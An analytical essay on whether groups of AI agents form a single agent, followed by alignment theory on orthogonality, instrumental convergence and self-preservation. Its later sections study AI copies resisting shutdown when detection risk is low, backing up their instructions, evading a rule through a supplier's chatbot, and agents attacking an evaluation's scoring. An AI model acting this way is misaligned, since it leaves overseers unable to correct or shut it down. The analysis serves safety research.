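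Some philosophers object that this overlooks how members try to control the group. Employee A could keep the pay rise by dishonestly voting that the danger isn't serious. Only C would then vote that it is, and the company would reject the sacrifice. Someone who treated the company as a single reasoner would conclude that it had changed its mind about the danger, and would miss what A was doing. This is a good reason to watch the members, but it doesn't show that treating a group as one agent always leads to bad predictions. We can test this by changing the members and checking whether the predictions still hold.

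### Changing the members or changing the group

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this idea into a formal test. It compares a detailed model, which treats each member as an agent, with a simple model, which treats the whole group as one. There are two ways to work out the effect of a change:

1. Make the change to the members or their surroundings, let them respond, and then summarise what they do as one action.
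2. Summarise the change first, as a change to the single agent or its surroundings, and then let the single agent respond.

If both ways give the same result for every change under consideration, the simple model is a valid summary of the detailed one. The group then counts as an agent if its decision-maker in the simple model always does what best serves some goal.

Suppose five of the copies decide together whether to wait until Monday. Each states the smallest saving per box that would make waiting worthwhile, and the system uses the middle figure. The copies state €2, €4, €6, €8 and €10, so the group waits if it expects to save at least €6 a box. The staff then tell the €4 copy that speed matters more than it thought, and it raises its figure to €12.

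- If we change the copy and then summarise, the figures are €2, €6, €8, €10 and €12. The middle one is now €8. When the expected saving is €7, the group orders on Friday.
- If we summarise and then change, we start with a single buyer who waits for a saving of at least €6. The staff's change raises this to €8. When the expected saving is €7, the buyer orders on Friday.

In simplified form, the requirement is:

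P(summary of what the members do, after change y) = P(what the single agent does, after change ω(y))

Here ω is the rule that translates a change to the members into a change to the single agent. Even a clever rule can't make every group pass, because once the rule has set the buyer's minimum at €8, the buyer has to match the group at every expected saving, not only at €7. The two sides must also match when nothing changes.

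A group can fail this test even if each of its members is sensible. Suppose the system picks one of the five copies at random each week and follows that copy's original figure. When the expected saving is €7, the system waits three weeks in five on average, whereas a buyer with a fixed minimum would make the same choice every week.

Jørgensen and colleagues also require the single agent to change its policy in at least some circumstances, which excludes trivial cases such as a utility function that values every outcome equally. They don't claim that this covers everything philosophers mean by agency.

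### A goal that neither part has

One example is actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design with two parts. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor tries to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward.

Suppose that an actor chooses between two suppliers, and the reward is 1 if the factory meets its production target and 0 if it doesn't. The factory meets its target 90% of the time when parts arrive punctually and 20% of the time when they are late. Alder is punctual 30% of the time and Birch 60%. The critic therefore predicts these average rewards:

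- Alder: (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.41
- Birch: (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.62

The actor chooses Birch. If Alder becomes punctual 80% of the time, its predicted reward rises to 0.76 and the actor switches to Alder. A single agent that wanted the factory to meet its target would make the same choices.

This is puzzling because neither the actor nor the critic has that goal. A standard method for reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither one, considered separately, has any incentive to influence whether the parts arrive on time. Kenton and colleagues, who devised the mouse-and-ice test for single agents, had suggested that the pair could also be drawn as a single agent but didn't argue for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model passes their test, whatever the probabilities are.

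Someone who checked the actor and the critic separately for a harmful goal could therefore find none, even if the two together were pursuing one. But the proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. The simple model also doesn't represent the critic, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions.

### When there is no group agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be an agent in this sense, except trivially, if its members never adapt. The proof assumes that each member's policy is fixed, so that it would stay the same whatever else changed in the system. It also assumes that the simple model keeps all the information the members respond to, and that each change in the simple model corresponds to some change to the members or their surroundings.

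A summary of the conditions a group faces must keep the information its members respond to. Suppose 300 simple programs order bolts whenever the price is below €190, but a manager's summary records only whether the price was above or below €200. For a month the low price is €195, and the programs never order. The next month it is €185, and they always order. The summary records the price as "low" in both months, so the group seems to have changed its policy, even though the programs followed the same rule throughout.

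This result applies to the factory's copies if a notice about a new contract counts as one more input to a fixed policy, but not if it counts as news, because then the copies are adapting. The same distinction mattered in the tests of a single copy. Treating the notice as news is more useful for predicting orders, and under that description the result doesn't apply.

Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such results will help with AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot their errors. The method could fail if the debaters colluded, but ruling out collusion would take a stronger result than this one because debaters normally adapt to each other.

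### A simulation of countries that vote

Real groups rarely match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated groups came to doing so. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on how much it should pollute, and each citizen has this utility function:

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the total from all five countries. A citizen gains from the first units of local pollution, gains less from each further unit, and loses from the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens.

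The researchers changed the citizens' preferences by lowering *a*, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute. They also built a simple model in which each country was a single agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers then tested the simple model on 500 new changes and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the usual level of pollution.

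| Voting method | How it works | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty their best policy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | The country chooses the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | One citizen, picked at random, decides for the country | 5.077 | 4.645 |

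The errors are averages, added up over the five countries. Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95% under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting and by 89% under median voting, but increased it by 9% under a random dictator.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result was certain in advance, apart from small errors in what the network learned, because the method adds up the citizens' utilities, and a sum of functions of this form has the same form. Leaving out the world total, if one citizen has the utility 0.5q − 2q² and another has 0.4q − 3q², their sum is 0.9q − 5q². If a tax lowers the first citizen's coefficient on q by 0.1, the sum becomes 0.8q − 5q², whether we apply the change to the citizen before adding or to the country afterward. Before the tax, the country's best level of pollution is 0.09, while the first citizen would prefer 0.125 and the second about 0.067. The country has a goal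 of its own in the sense that it aims for a level neither citizen would have picked.

Median voting is the more informative case, because nobody had shown beforehand that it would make a country behave like an agent with this kind of utility function. The result for a random dictator is harder to interpret because even the baseline did badly, since pollution depended heavily on which citizen was drawn. The large error shows that the researchers didn't find a useful translation from citizens to countries, but part of it comes from the randomness of the draw. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a demonstration of their method, and it isn't evidence about real countries.

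The citizens were the same throughout, so the voting method made the difference. Similarly, to tell whether the 300 copies form an agent, the factory staff have to study how the copies' choices combine, not just one copy on its own.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

It would be natural to assume that agents with the same goal automatically act as one. Jørgensen and colleagues give a counterexample, which we can adapt to the factory. Two copies both want the factory to save as much as possible, and a supplier offers a discount if their orders arrive together:

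| | Copy 2 orders on Friday | Copy 2 orders on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 orders on Friday | Factory saves €100 | No saving |
| Copy 1 orders on Monday | No saving | Factory saves €200 |

A single agent that placed both orders would always choose Monday. But if each copy expects the other to order on Friday, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may both order on Friday and save only €100. The pair fails the test because the copies can choose a day that a single agent never would.

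They would pass if each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, since both would then choose Monday. Jørgensen and colleagues note that AI agents may have unusual reasons to make such assumptions, because they may be dealing with copies of themselves. A copy that knows its partner has the same weights and has read the same notes might expect the partner to make the same choice. It would then only need to compare what happens if both order on Friday with what happens if both order on Monday.

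METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how an evaluation was scored. Each agent could have had that aim separately, so a shared aim doesn't by itself show that the 700 were one agent.

### Coordination among language models

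In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten language models play a guessing game to find out when they work together as a unit. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

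Agents that all think alike do badly at this game. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 304. If all ten react to "too high" by making the same large cut, the next total is likely to be too low. The group needs some agents to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions:

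- The plain instructions only explained the game.
- The persona instructions also gave each agent a character, with a name, an occupation, a personality and values.
- The last set added to these characters an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

To detect coordination, Riedl measured whether the group as a whole held information about its own future that its members didn't hold separately. One of the measures was:

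S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

V is the state of the group, in this case how far its total is from the target. X is one agent's guess, and Σ adds up the results for all the agents. I(A; B) is the number of bits of information that A gives about B, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Two simple cases show what the score means:

- Two agents each guess high or low, and what the group does next depends only on whether their guesses match. Either guess alone tells us nothing, but the two together settle the matter. The score is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.
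- Two agents always make the same guess, and that guess settles what the group does next. Either agent alone tells us everything. The score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

A positive score is therefore a sign of coordination that we couldn't find by looking at the agents one at a time. A negative score is harder to interpret, because duplicated information can hide coordination.

By pooling many groups, Riedl found some coordination beyond the parts under each of the three sets of instructions. On the measure above, only about 3.5% of individual groups gave a statistically significant result, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. The finding therefore applies to groups like these on average, and the measure would be a poor way to diagnose any particular group.

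The instructions made a clearer difference to whether the coordination served the group's goal. Riedl tested how well the current guesses of any three agents predicted the group's distance from its target in the next round. With the plain and persona instructions, the guesses predicted almost nothing. When the agents were also told to think about the others, their guesses helped predict that distance, and the agents settled into more distinct and stable roles. But the guesses of three agents predicted it no better than those of the best two among them, so the coordination seems to have been fairly simple. Riedl suggests that each agent was adjusting to the group's total, which was the only thing it got feedback on.

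The groups with the extra instruction didn't succeed significantly more often. Groups were more likely to succeed when their agents combined overlapping information with complementary contributions, but neither was enough alone. In Riedl's tests with other models, three larger ones gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to combine its own search with the group's feedback.

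These results come from a single game and models from 2025 or earlier. They also concern coordination rather than group agency, because the instructions gave every agent the goal of reaching the target. Still, they suggest that a short instruction can change how a set of agents works together even if their model and goal stay the same. At the factory, adding one such line to each copy's instructions might change what the 300 do together without making any copy more or less thrifty.

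### Goals that no member represents

A group may also have a goal that none of its members has. Ants in many species lay a scent as they carry food home, and other ants follow it. Ants on a short route make more trips in an hour than ants on a long one, so the scent builds up faster there and attracts still more ants. The colony ends up using the short route, and may switch to the long one if someone blocks it, though no ant has compared the two.

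Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces that agents leave in a shared environment. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, compare it with how language model agents use shared notes and files. They point out that researchers can read and edit these traces, and can rerun the agents with a trace removed to see what difference it made. Doing this with scent would be much harder.

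The ants also show a limit of the result about fixed policies. Each ant may follow the same simple rules all its life. But if we describe the colony without mentioning the scent, we group together situations to which the ants respond differently, so the result doesn't prevent us from treating the colony as an agent that prefers short routes.

In the factory, the notice board could work like the scent. Suppose each copy notes on the board which supplier it used and tends to choose suppliers that appear often in recent notes. If copies that deal with cheap suppliers finish sooner and write more notes, a growing share of orders will go to cheap suppliers, even if no copy is trying to save money. An investigator who tested the copies one at a time might correctly conclude that none of them wanted low prices, but would be wrong to infer that the system as a whole didn't pursue them.

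### Testing the 300 copies

The most obvious experiment, giving all 300 copies the same news and watching them respond alike, can't show whether they act as one. If the staff announced that prices will rise on Monday, the copies would all order at once whether they were a single thrifty buyer or 300 separate ones.

The causal test has the same weakness if the staff use only experiments of this kind. When no copy's order affects another copy's price, the total cost of the 300 orders is lowest if each copy places its own cheapest order. The copies would then match a single buyer perfectly without communicating. List's argument gives a reason not to call them a group agent, because we can explain every order without mentioning the group. The staff therefore need to test situations in which the copies' choices affect one another.

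Two experiments would test whether 300 copies of an AI agent, each placing its own order, act as one. In one, a supplier tells a copy that if it pays €10 extra on its own order, each of the other 299 will save €1. In the other, the supplier takes €10 off every box if all 300 orders arrive on Friday and €20 off if they all arrive on Monday, but gives no discount if the orders are split between the two days.

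| Experiment | Each copy wants a low price on its own orders | Each copy wants a low total bill but decides separately | The 300 act as one buyer that wants a low total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise on Monday | All order at once | All order at once | All order at once |
| One copy can pay €10 so that the rest save €299 | It refuses | It pays | It pays |
| The discount depends on ordering together | They may settle on Friday or split | They may settle on Friday or split | All wait until Monday |

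If all the copies wait until Monday, the staff should repeat the experiment with different days and discounts, since separate copies may also arrive at the best result by luck. They should then find out how the copies coordinate, starting by running the experiment again with the notice board closed. If the copies now order on different days, they were probably using the board to agree on one. If they still all wait, they may be making the same choice because they have the same weights and instructions. To check this, the staff can replace 50 of the copies with a different model, still with the board closed. Copies that relied on their similarity should now find it harder to order together.

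These experiments show whether the copies can act as one. To learn how well the idea of a single buyer predicts ordinary orders, the staff can follow the design of the voting simulation:

1. Choose a summary, such as the number of orders held back each Friday.
2. Make 40 different changes to the copies, such as telling 60 of them to put speed before price, or 100 of them to expect a price rise.
3. Use 30 of the changes to learn how each one alters the preferences or beliefs of an imagined single buyer.
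4. Use this buyer to predict the effect of the remaining ten changes.
5. Compare its errors with those of a baseline that expects no change, and with those of a model that treats each copy separately.

Suppose the baseline is wrong by 40 orders on average and the single-buyer model by four. That is a 90% reduction in error, about as good as median voting. But if the model of separate copies is also wrong by only four, treating the 300 as a group adds nothing to the explanation, and the staff don't need to say that the 300 want anything together. If the separate-copies model is wrong by 20, the staff have good evidence that the 300 do want something together.

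They could then run the single-agent tests on the whole system to see how strongly the group pursues low prices. The group's goal may differ from what the copies prefer separately, as it did for Pettit's employees. It may also change when the staff alter what some of the copies want, as one would expect of a mind whose goals are made up of its parts' goals.

The notice board experiments matter most if the staff ever want to stop the copies acting together. If the copies need the board to agree, closing it would be enough. If they act together because they are alike, closing it would not stop them, and the staff would have to vary the copies' instructions or use more than one model.

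## Predicting the goals of future AI from theory

The factory's staff can test their ordering system, but someone deciding whether to build a much more capable system has nothing to test yet. Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, try to work out from general premises what goals such a system would have. Human assumptions can easily slip into these premises because there is no behaviour yet to contradict them.

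### The space of possible minds

Much of the theory starts by imagining a space of all possible minds. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces this idea to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. The AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures humanity as a tiny dot in this space, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much in brain design. That limit doesn't apply to artificial minds, which need not have any design in common.

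Yudkowsky concludes that we should avoid generalising about all minds. A trillion bits can specify up to 2^1,000,000,000,000 different minds, and a claim that all minds or no minds do something is false if there is even one exception.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. He argues that their personalities seem vastly different only because we are used to comparing people with other people, and that their brains would look almost the same.

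Yudkowsky also warns that people predict an unfamiliar mind by imagining what they would do in its place. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and probably didn't consider whether an insect would. Bostrom adds that an AI's motives could be even less human than an alien's. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young, but an AI need not care about any of these.

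The large space of possible minds means that many kinds of mind could exist, but it is very weak evidence about which kinds are likely. Almost no random string of a thousand letters makes sense, yet most pages in a library do, because people wrote them. Engineers don't pick minds at random either, so anyone who thinks that future AI systems will probably have strange motives needs an argument about how engineers make them.

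Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also reject the opposite mistake of treating an AI as a stereotypical machine, which they call "mechanomorphism" in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said no machine would ever beat him, but IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest he expected a machine to play like a person without intuition. Deep Blue instead searched through enormous numbers of possible continuations and found moves that looked inspired.

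Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to two arguments that would support their own fears. One is that AI systems will take revenge for unpaid work, which assumes human resentment. The other is that AI systems will blindly carry out a task without realising that people wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable system to understand what people wanted, but worry that it won't care.

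### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and "intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. To plan is to search for actions that lead to a result.
2. An agent can run this search for any result, whether that is curing a disease or counting the grains of sand on a beach.
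3. Getting better at the search doesn't by itself change which result the agent is after.

Step 3 is the controversial one, because a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover what is worth wanting and start to want it. David Hume would have denied this, because he thought beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Bostrom replies that the thesis can be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override such a discovery, or it might plan superbly without ever making the discovery.

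Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

Intelligence and goals limit each other in some ways. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, add that a goal partly determines which abilities a system needs. For example, a program that finds a family's best holiday photographs needs computer vision, not algebra software. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower thesis that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

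The factory is a modest example of orthogonality. The same model can buy cheaply for one customer and quickly for another without becoming less competent. But developers also train such models to refuse some instructions, so in practice skill and goals aren't completely independent.

The thesis is a good answer to the claim that a very intelligent machine is bound to be kind. It doesn't imply that such a machine will be unkind, and Bostrom acknowledges that it doesn't show how easy any particular goal would be to build in. He did think an AI that only counts sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That seems right if programmers write the goal by hand, but it is less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing before anyone trains them to pursue anything.

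### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis could help predict some of an AI's behaviour even if the AI could have almost any final goal. Some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) had already argued for a version of this in *The Basic AI Drives*. He used the word "drives" for tendencies that an advanced AI of any design will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Like Russell's coffee-fetching machine, it would resist being switched off. It would also want money for chess books and tutors, and it would resist anyone who tried to make it value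 checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on the robot feeling fear or greed, so comparing it to a paranoid sociopath obsessed with chess adds a human picture that the argument doesn't need. Bostrom makes a related complaint about the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower has to hold back. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file a tax return, even though most have good reasons to do it.

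Bostrom discusses five intermediate goals and gives exceptions to each:

| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can work for its goal later | Its goal doesn't extend into the future |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with other goals would pursue those instead | Others will cooperate only if the agent changes its goals |
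| Better reasoning and more knowledge | Decisions improve | The agent can rely on expert advice, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | The same materials produce more | Development costs more than it gains |
| More resources | The agent can do more | Resources are expensive to get, or rivals already hold them |

The sea squirt is one exception. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

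An agent with a modest goal can still have a reason to gather resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck the count. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if it loses nothing by doing so and has nothing better to do. Any penalty for using resources would eventually make it stop.

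The argument for self-preservation applies only if the agent's final goal extends into the future, its survival makes success more likely, it recognises this, and the benefits of protecting itself outweigh the drawbacks. A phone's navigation program meets only the first two conditions. It can't guide the driver to the address if the program crashes, but it does nothing to prevent a crash because it doesn't represent its own survival as something that affects the journey.

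The instrumental convergence thesis is hard to test on a single system. If a system lets someone switch it off, it may have no lasting goal, or it may have calculated that resistance would fail. Bostrom cautions that we can't use the thesis to predict which actions a superintelligent agent would take, because the agent might find methods that no person has thought of. The thesis is more useful for choosing what to check, such as whether a system tries to copy itself or obtain more computing power.

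### Do coherent preferences amount to a goal?

Both theories assume an agent that has goals. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro gave a reason to expect advanced AI systems to become such agents. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without getting anywhere better.

Other people could profit from such preferences. Suppose that the ordering system prefers Alder to Birch, Birch to Cedar, and Cedar to Alder, and will pay €5 to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with a contract from Cedar and a broker offers it a series of switches:

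1. It pays €5 to switch from Cedar to Birch.
2. It pays €5 to switch from Birch to Alder.
3. It pays €5 to switch from Alder to Cedar.

The system has lost €15 and has the contract it started with. After ten rounds of this, which economists call a money pump, it will have lost €150.

The expected utility theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1940s, generalises the point. On Omohundro's account, an agent avoids this kind of exploitation only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that rivals already exploit, but an AI that could rewrite itself would also look for unexploited weaknesses and remove them when doing so took few enough resources. Omohundro concludes that such systems will come closer and closer to maximising a utility function.

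Bostrom doubts that the pressure toward coherent beliefs is so general. An agent that never meets a dishonest bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having incoherent beliefs. Making them coherent would take effort that it could put toward its goals.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in 2018. Coherence places no limit on what the utility function is about, so even a system that appears to have no goal can maximise one. To see why, take any fixed rule for acting, such as "hold every order for three days", and define:

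U(history) = 1 if every action in the history follows the rule, and 0 otherwise

A copy that follows the rule always gets the highest possible score under U. It never makes a trade that lowers its score, so no broker can exploit it. But knowing U doesn't help predict what the copy will do, because we had to know the rule before we could write U down. MacDermott and colleagues gave a similar warning about measuring a system's goals by its own actions. U also gives the copy no reason to gather money or computing power.

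Even the money pump argument depends on what the agent cares about. Someone who enjoys driving might be happy to circle between Memphis, New York and Chicago, and wouldn't be wasting fuel by doing so.

Coherence therefore supports instrumental convergence only if the system's preferences concern lasting results in the world. There is some reason to expect such preferences when developers reward a system for results, as they do when they train agents to finish long tasks. Coherent choices may not be enough in current models either, since the models Zhou and Ackerman tested worked no harder for the outcomes they preferred.

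### One agent, one boundary, one lasting goal

Bostrom and Omohundro imagine agents without many human traits, including fear, boredom and a desire to survive for its own sake. But like a typical person, each agent is usually still a single entity with a fixed boundary and a lasting final goal.

Bostrom partly drops the assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary. Software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and change their personalities, so a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggests that it could then be better to tell agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. Keeping the same goal would be a key part of an agent's survival. This approach works only if the goal is stable enough to track as it passes from one process to another.

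The boundary of a human self isn't completely fixed either. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, the biologist Michael Levin argues that every intelligence is a collective and that the line between self and world can move. When a cell becomes cancerous, it loses contact with the networks that connected it to the body and starts treating the rest of the body as its surroundings. Levin says the cell's self has become smaller, not that the cell has become more selfish. Similarly, a copy that stopped reading the notice board might start treating the other 299 copies as competitors for the cheapest bolts.

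Levin also thinks that all active agents share some traits, including vulnerability to damage and a desire to understand the world. The desire to understand is probably not universal. Living things have to learn about their surroundings to survive, but someone could build a system that pursues a narrow goal and seeks only the information it needs.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI would consist of many services rather than a single agent. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. At a factory, one service might compare prices, another might check stock, and a third might draft the orders. People could get the benefits of very capable AI without building a single agent with a lasting goal of its own.

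This is a real alternative, because a system can do many tasks without containing one agent that does them all. But even if each service is limited, the whole system could still have a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues showed that an actor and a critic can together act like an agent with a goal that neither has alone. If the factory's services passed their results to one another and learned from the final bill, the staff would still need to test the whole system. Companies may also choose to build long-running agents because such agents need less supervision.

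### Self-preservation in the ordering system

Suppose the 300 copies are trying to reduce the factory's total bill, and each saves €40 a week. Together they save 300 × 40 = €12,000 a week. If someone closes one copy and nothing replaces it, the others save 299 × 40 = €11,960. The weekly savings fall by 1/300, or about 0.33%.

| What the staff do | Weekly saving afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Close one copy | €11,960 | 0.33% |
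| Close 30 copies | €10,800 | 10% |
| Move all 300 to an equally good model with the same instructions | €12,000 | 0% |
| Rewrite the instructions so that all 300 ignore prices | €0 | 100% |

Resisting closure would carry its own risk. Suppose that a copy can keep itself running, but that the staff will shut down the whole system if they notice. If p is the probability that they notice, resisting gives an expected saving of 12,000 × (1 − p). This is better than accepting closure only if:

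12,000 × (1 − p) > 11,960, which means p < 1/300

So resistance makes sense only if the risk of detection is below about 0.33%. If a copy working alone accepted closure, the savings would fall to zero, so any chance of success would favour resisting. The theory therefore predicts that 300 copies with a shared goal will do much less to protect each copy than to protect whatever carries the goal.

In this case that is mainly the instructions, so the staff should check whether copies back them up or write "keep costs down" where future copies will read it. If the staff looked only for copies that resisted closure, they might miss this.

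Omohundro agrees that the loss of one copy matters less when there are many. He adds that a copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Suppose the staff replace one copy, and the old copy thinks there is a 95% chance that the new one will be equally thrifty and a 5% chance that it will save nothing. The expected loss is 0.05 × €40 = €2 a week, or about 0.017% of the total, so the old copy still has a reason to resist, but a very weak one.

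The prediction depends on the copy's goal. A copy that cares only about getting low prices on its own orders would lose everything it cares about when it was shut down, however many other copies there were. A copy whose final goal is to follow its instructions would have no reason to keep the old instructions, since it could follow new ones just as well. Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals applies only to final goals, and the old instructions aren't one. A copy that cares only about today's order would have no reason to protect next month's instructions.

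### How alien will future motives be?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AI systems to have motives that are very strange by human standards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, who was about to start work at Anthropic, summarises the main argument of their book:

1. Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
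2. What such systems want most is a world that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. If people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will therefore take over and create a world that is almost worthless to people.

Besides the size of mind space, an argument about empathy supports the first step. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that human empathy began with a shortcut. Our ancestors' brains were alike, so natural selection could use the same machinery to represent oneself and to imagine others. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, doesn't start from a human-like brain, so it can't take the same shortcut. An AI could become very good at predicting what hurts people without being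 troubled by their pain.

Motives that produce good behaviour in training may produce different behaviour in new conditions. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* compares this to people's diets, which now differ greatly from what their ancestors evolved to eat. An AI that became much more capable would face an even larger change in conditions.

Carlsmith isn't sure the first step is right, because language models begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing and acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before later training shapes what they do. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't give early humans the explicit aim of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A system can understand honesty without valuing it, but Carlsmith thinks early understanding makes human concepts more likely to shape its motives.

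Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *If AIs are trained on human data* that such data helps, but not much. They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which makes success far more likely but still almost impossible. The comparison is unfair because training corrects a model's errors, and nobody corrects the monkeys'. Their stronger point is that an AI would have to care about human concepts in exactly the right way, because motives loosely related to kindness might still lead to terrible results.

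The behaviour of current models gives each side some evidence. Carlsmith notes that models have deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly for reasons people can understand, such as finishing the task. He fairly complains that pessimists count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. But these models weren't capable of taking over the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about what happens once a system is, so good behaviour before then can't fully answer their concern.

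Carlsmith still expects future motives to be strange in important ways. He mainly disagrees with the second step. He accepts that a powerful AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could ruin the world by pursuing them as hard as possible, but he doesn't think people need to build one. He thinks they need systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. A system could do this for reasons no person would have. Image classifiers make some mistakes that people would never make, but can still be reliable enough to use.

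The factory's staff might want a copy never to alter its own instructions. For that, it only has to refuse in every case where it could actually alter them, even if it doesn't love the factory or understand loyalty as people do. But a copy that also badly wants low prices might obey the letter of the rule by getting a supplier's chatbot to make the change. Carlsmith recognises this kind of danger. He also admits that strange motives make a system's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems smarter than people.

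Another proposal is to deliberately make AI motives more human. Sarma and Hay distinguish anthropomorphic bias, which is assuming that an AI will resemble us, from anthropomorphic design, which is building one that does. They suggest starting from emotional systems that humans share with other mammals, such as attachment and play. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explores a similar approach, on the grounds that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows what code would produce the right motives. Human-like motives could also include ambition and spite, so designers would have to choose which ones to copy.

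### Do these fears project human traits?

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that fears specific to AI are anthropomorphic. He accepts that AI can be dangerous in the way that bridges and chemicals are, but he thinks people also take vague ideas about themselves, such as intelligence and intention, and imagine an AI with a "super" version of each. He calls this hyperanthropomorphic projection.

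He argues that such fears make sense only if there is something it is like to be the AI, as there is for a bat, and if its experience connects it to reality more fully than ours does. He grants that a computer might have experiences, but denies that the systems people are building have them. He also objects to measuring intelligence by how many moves ahead a system can think, because a printed bus timetable that runs for a thousand stops before it repeats would then count as smarter than anyone who can't memorise it.

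The timetable example is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from one number. But a timetable doesn't change when a road closes, whereas a navigation program finds another route to the same address. Tests of goal-directedness are designed to detect this difference, and they don't depend on whether the program has conscious experiences.

Rao's requirement of experience also doesn't apply to Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. The chess robot needs a goal, a way to predict the effects of its actions, and the ability to act. It could resist being unplugged without experiencing anything, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov without any passion for chess. Rao's charge is stronger against the assumption that a future AI will be a single agent with one lasting goal, because people know that arrangement mainly from their own lives.

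## Human assumptions in fiction compared with alignment theory

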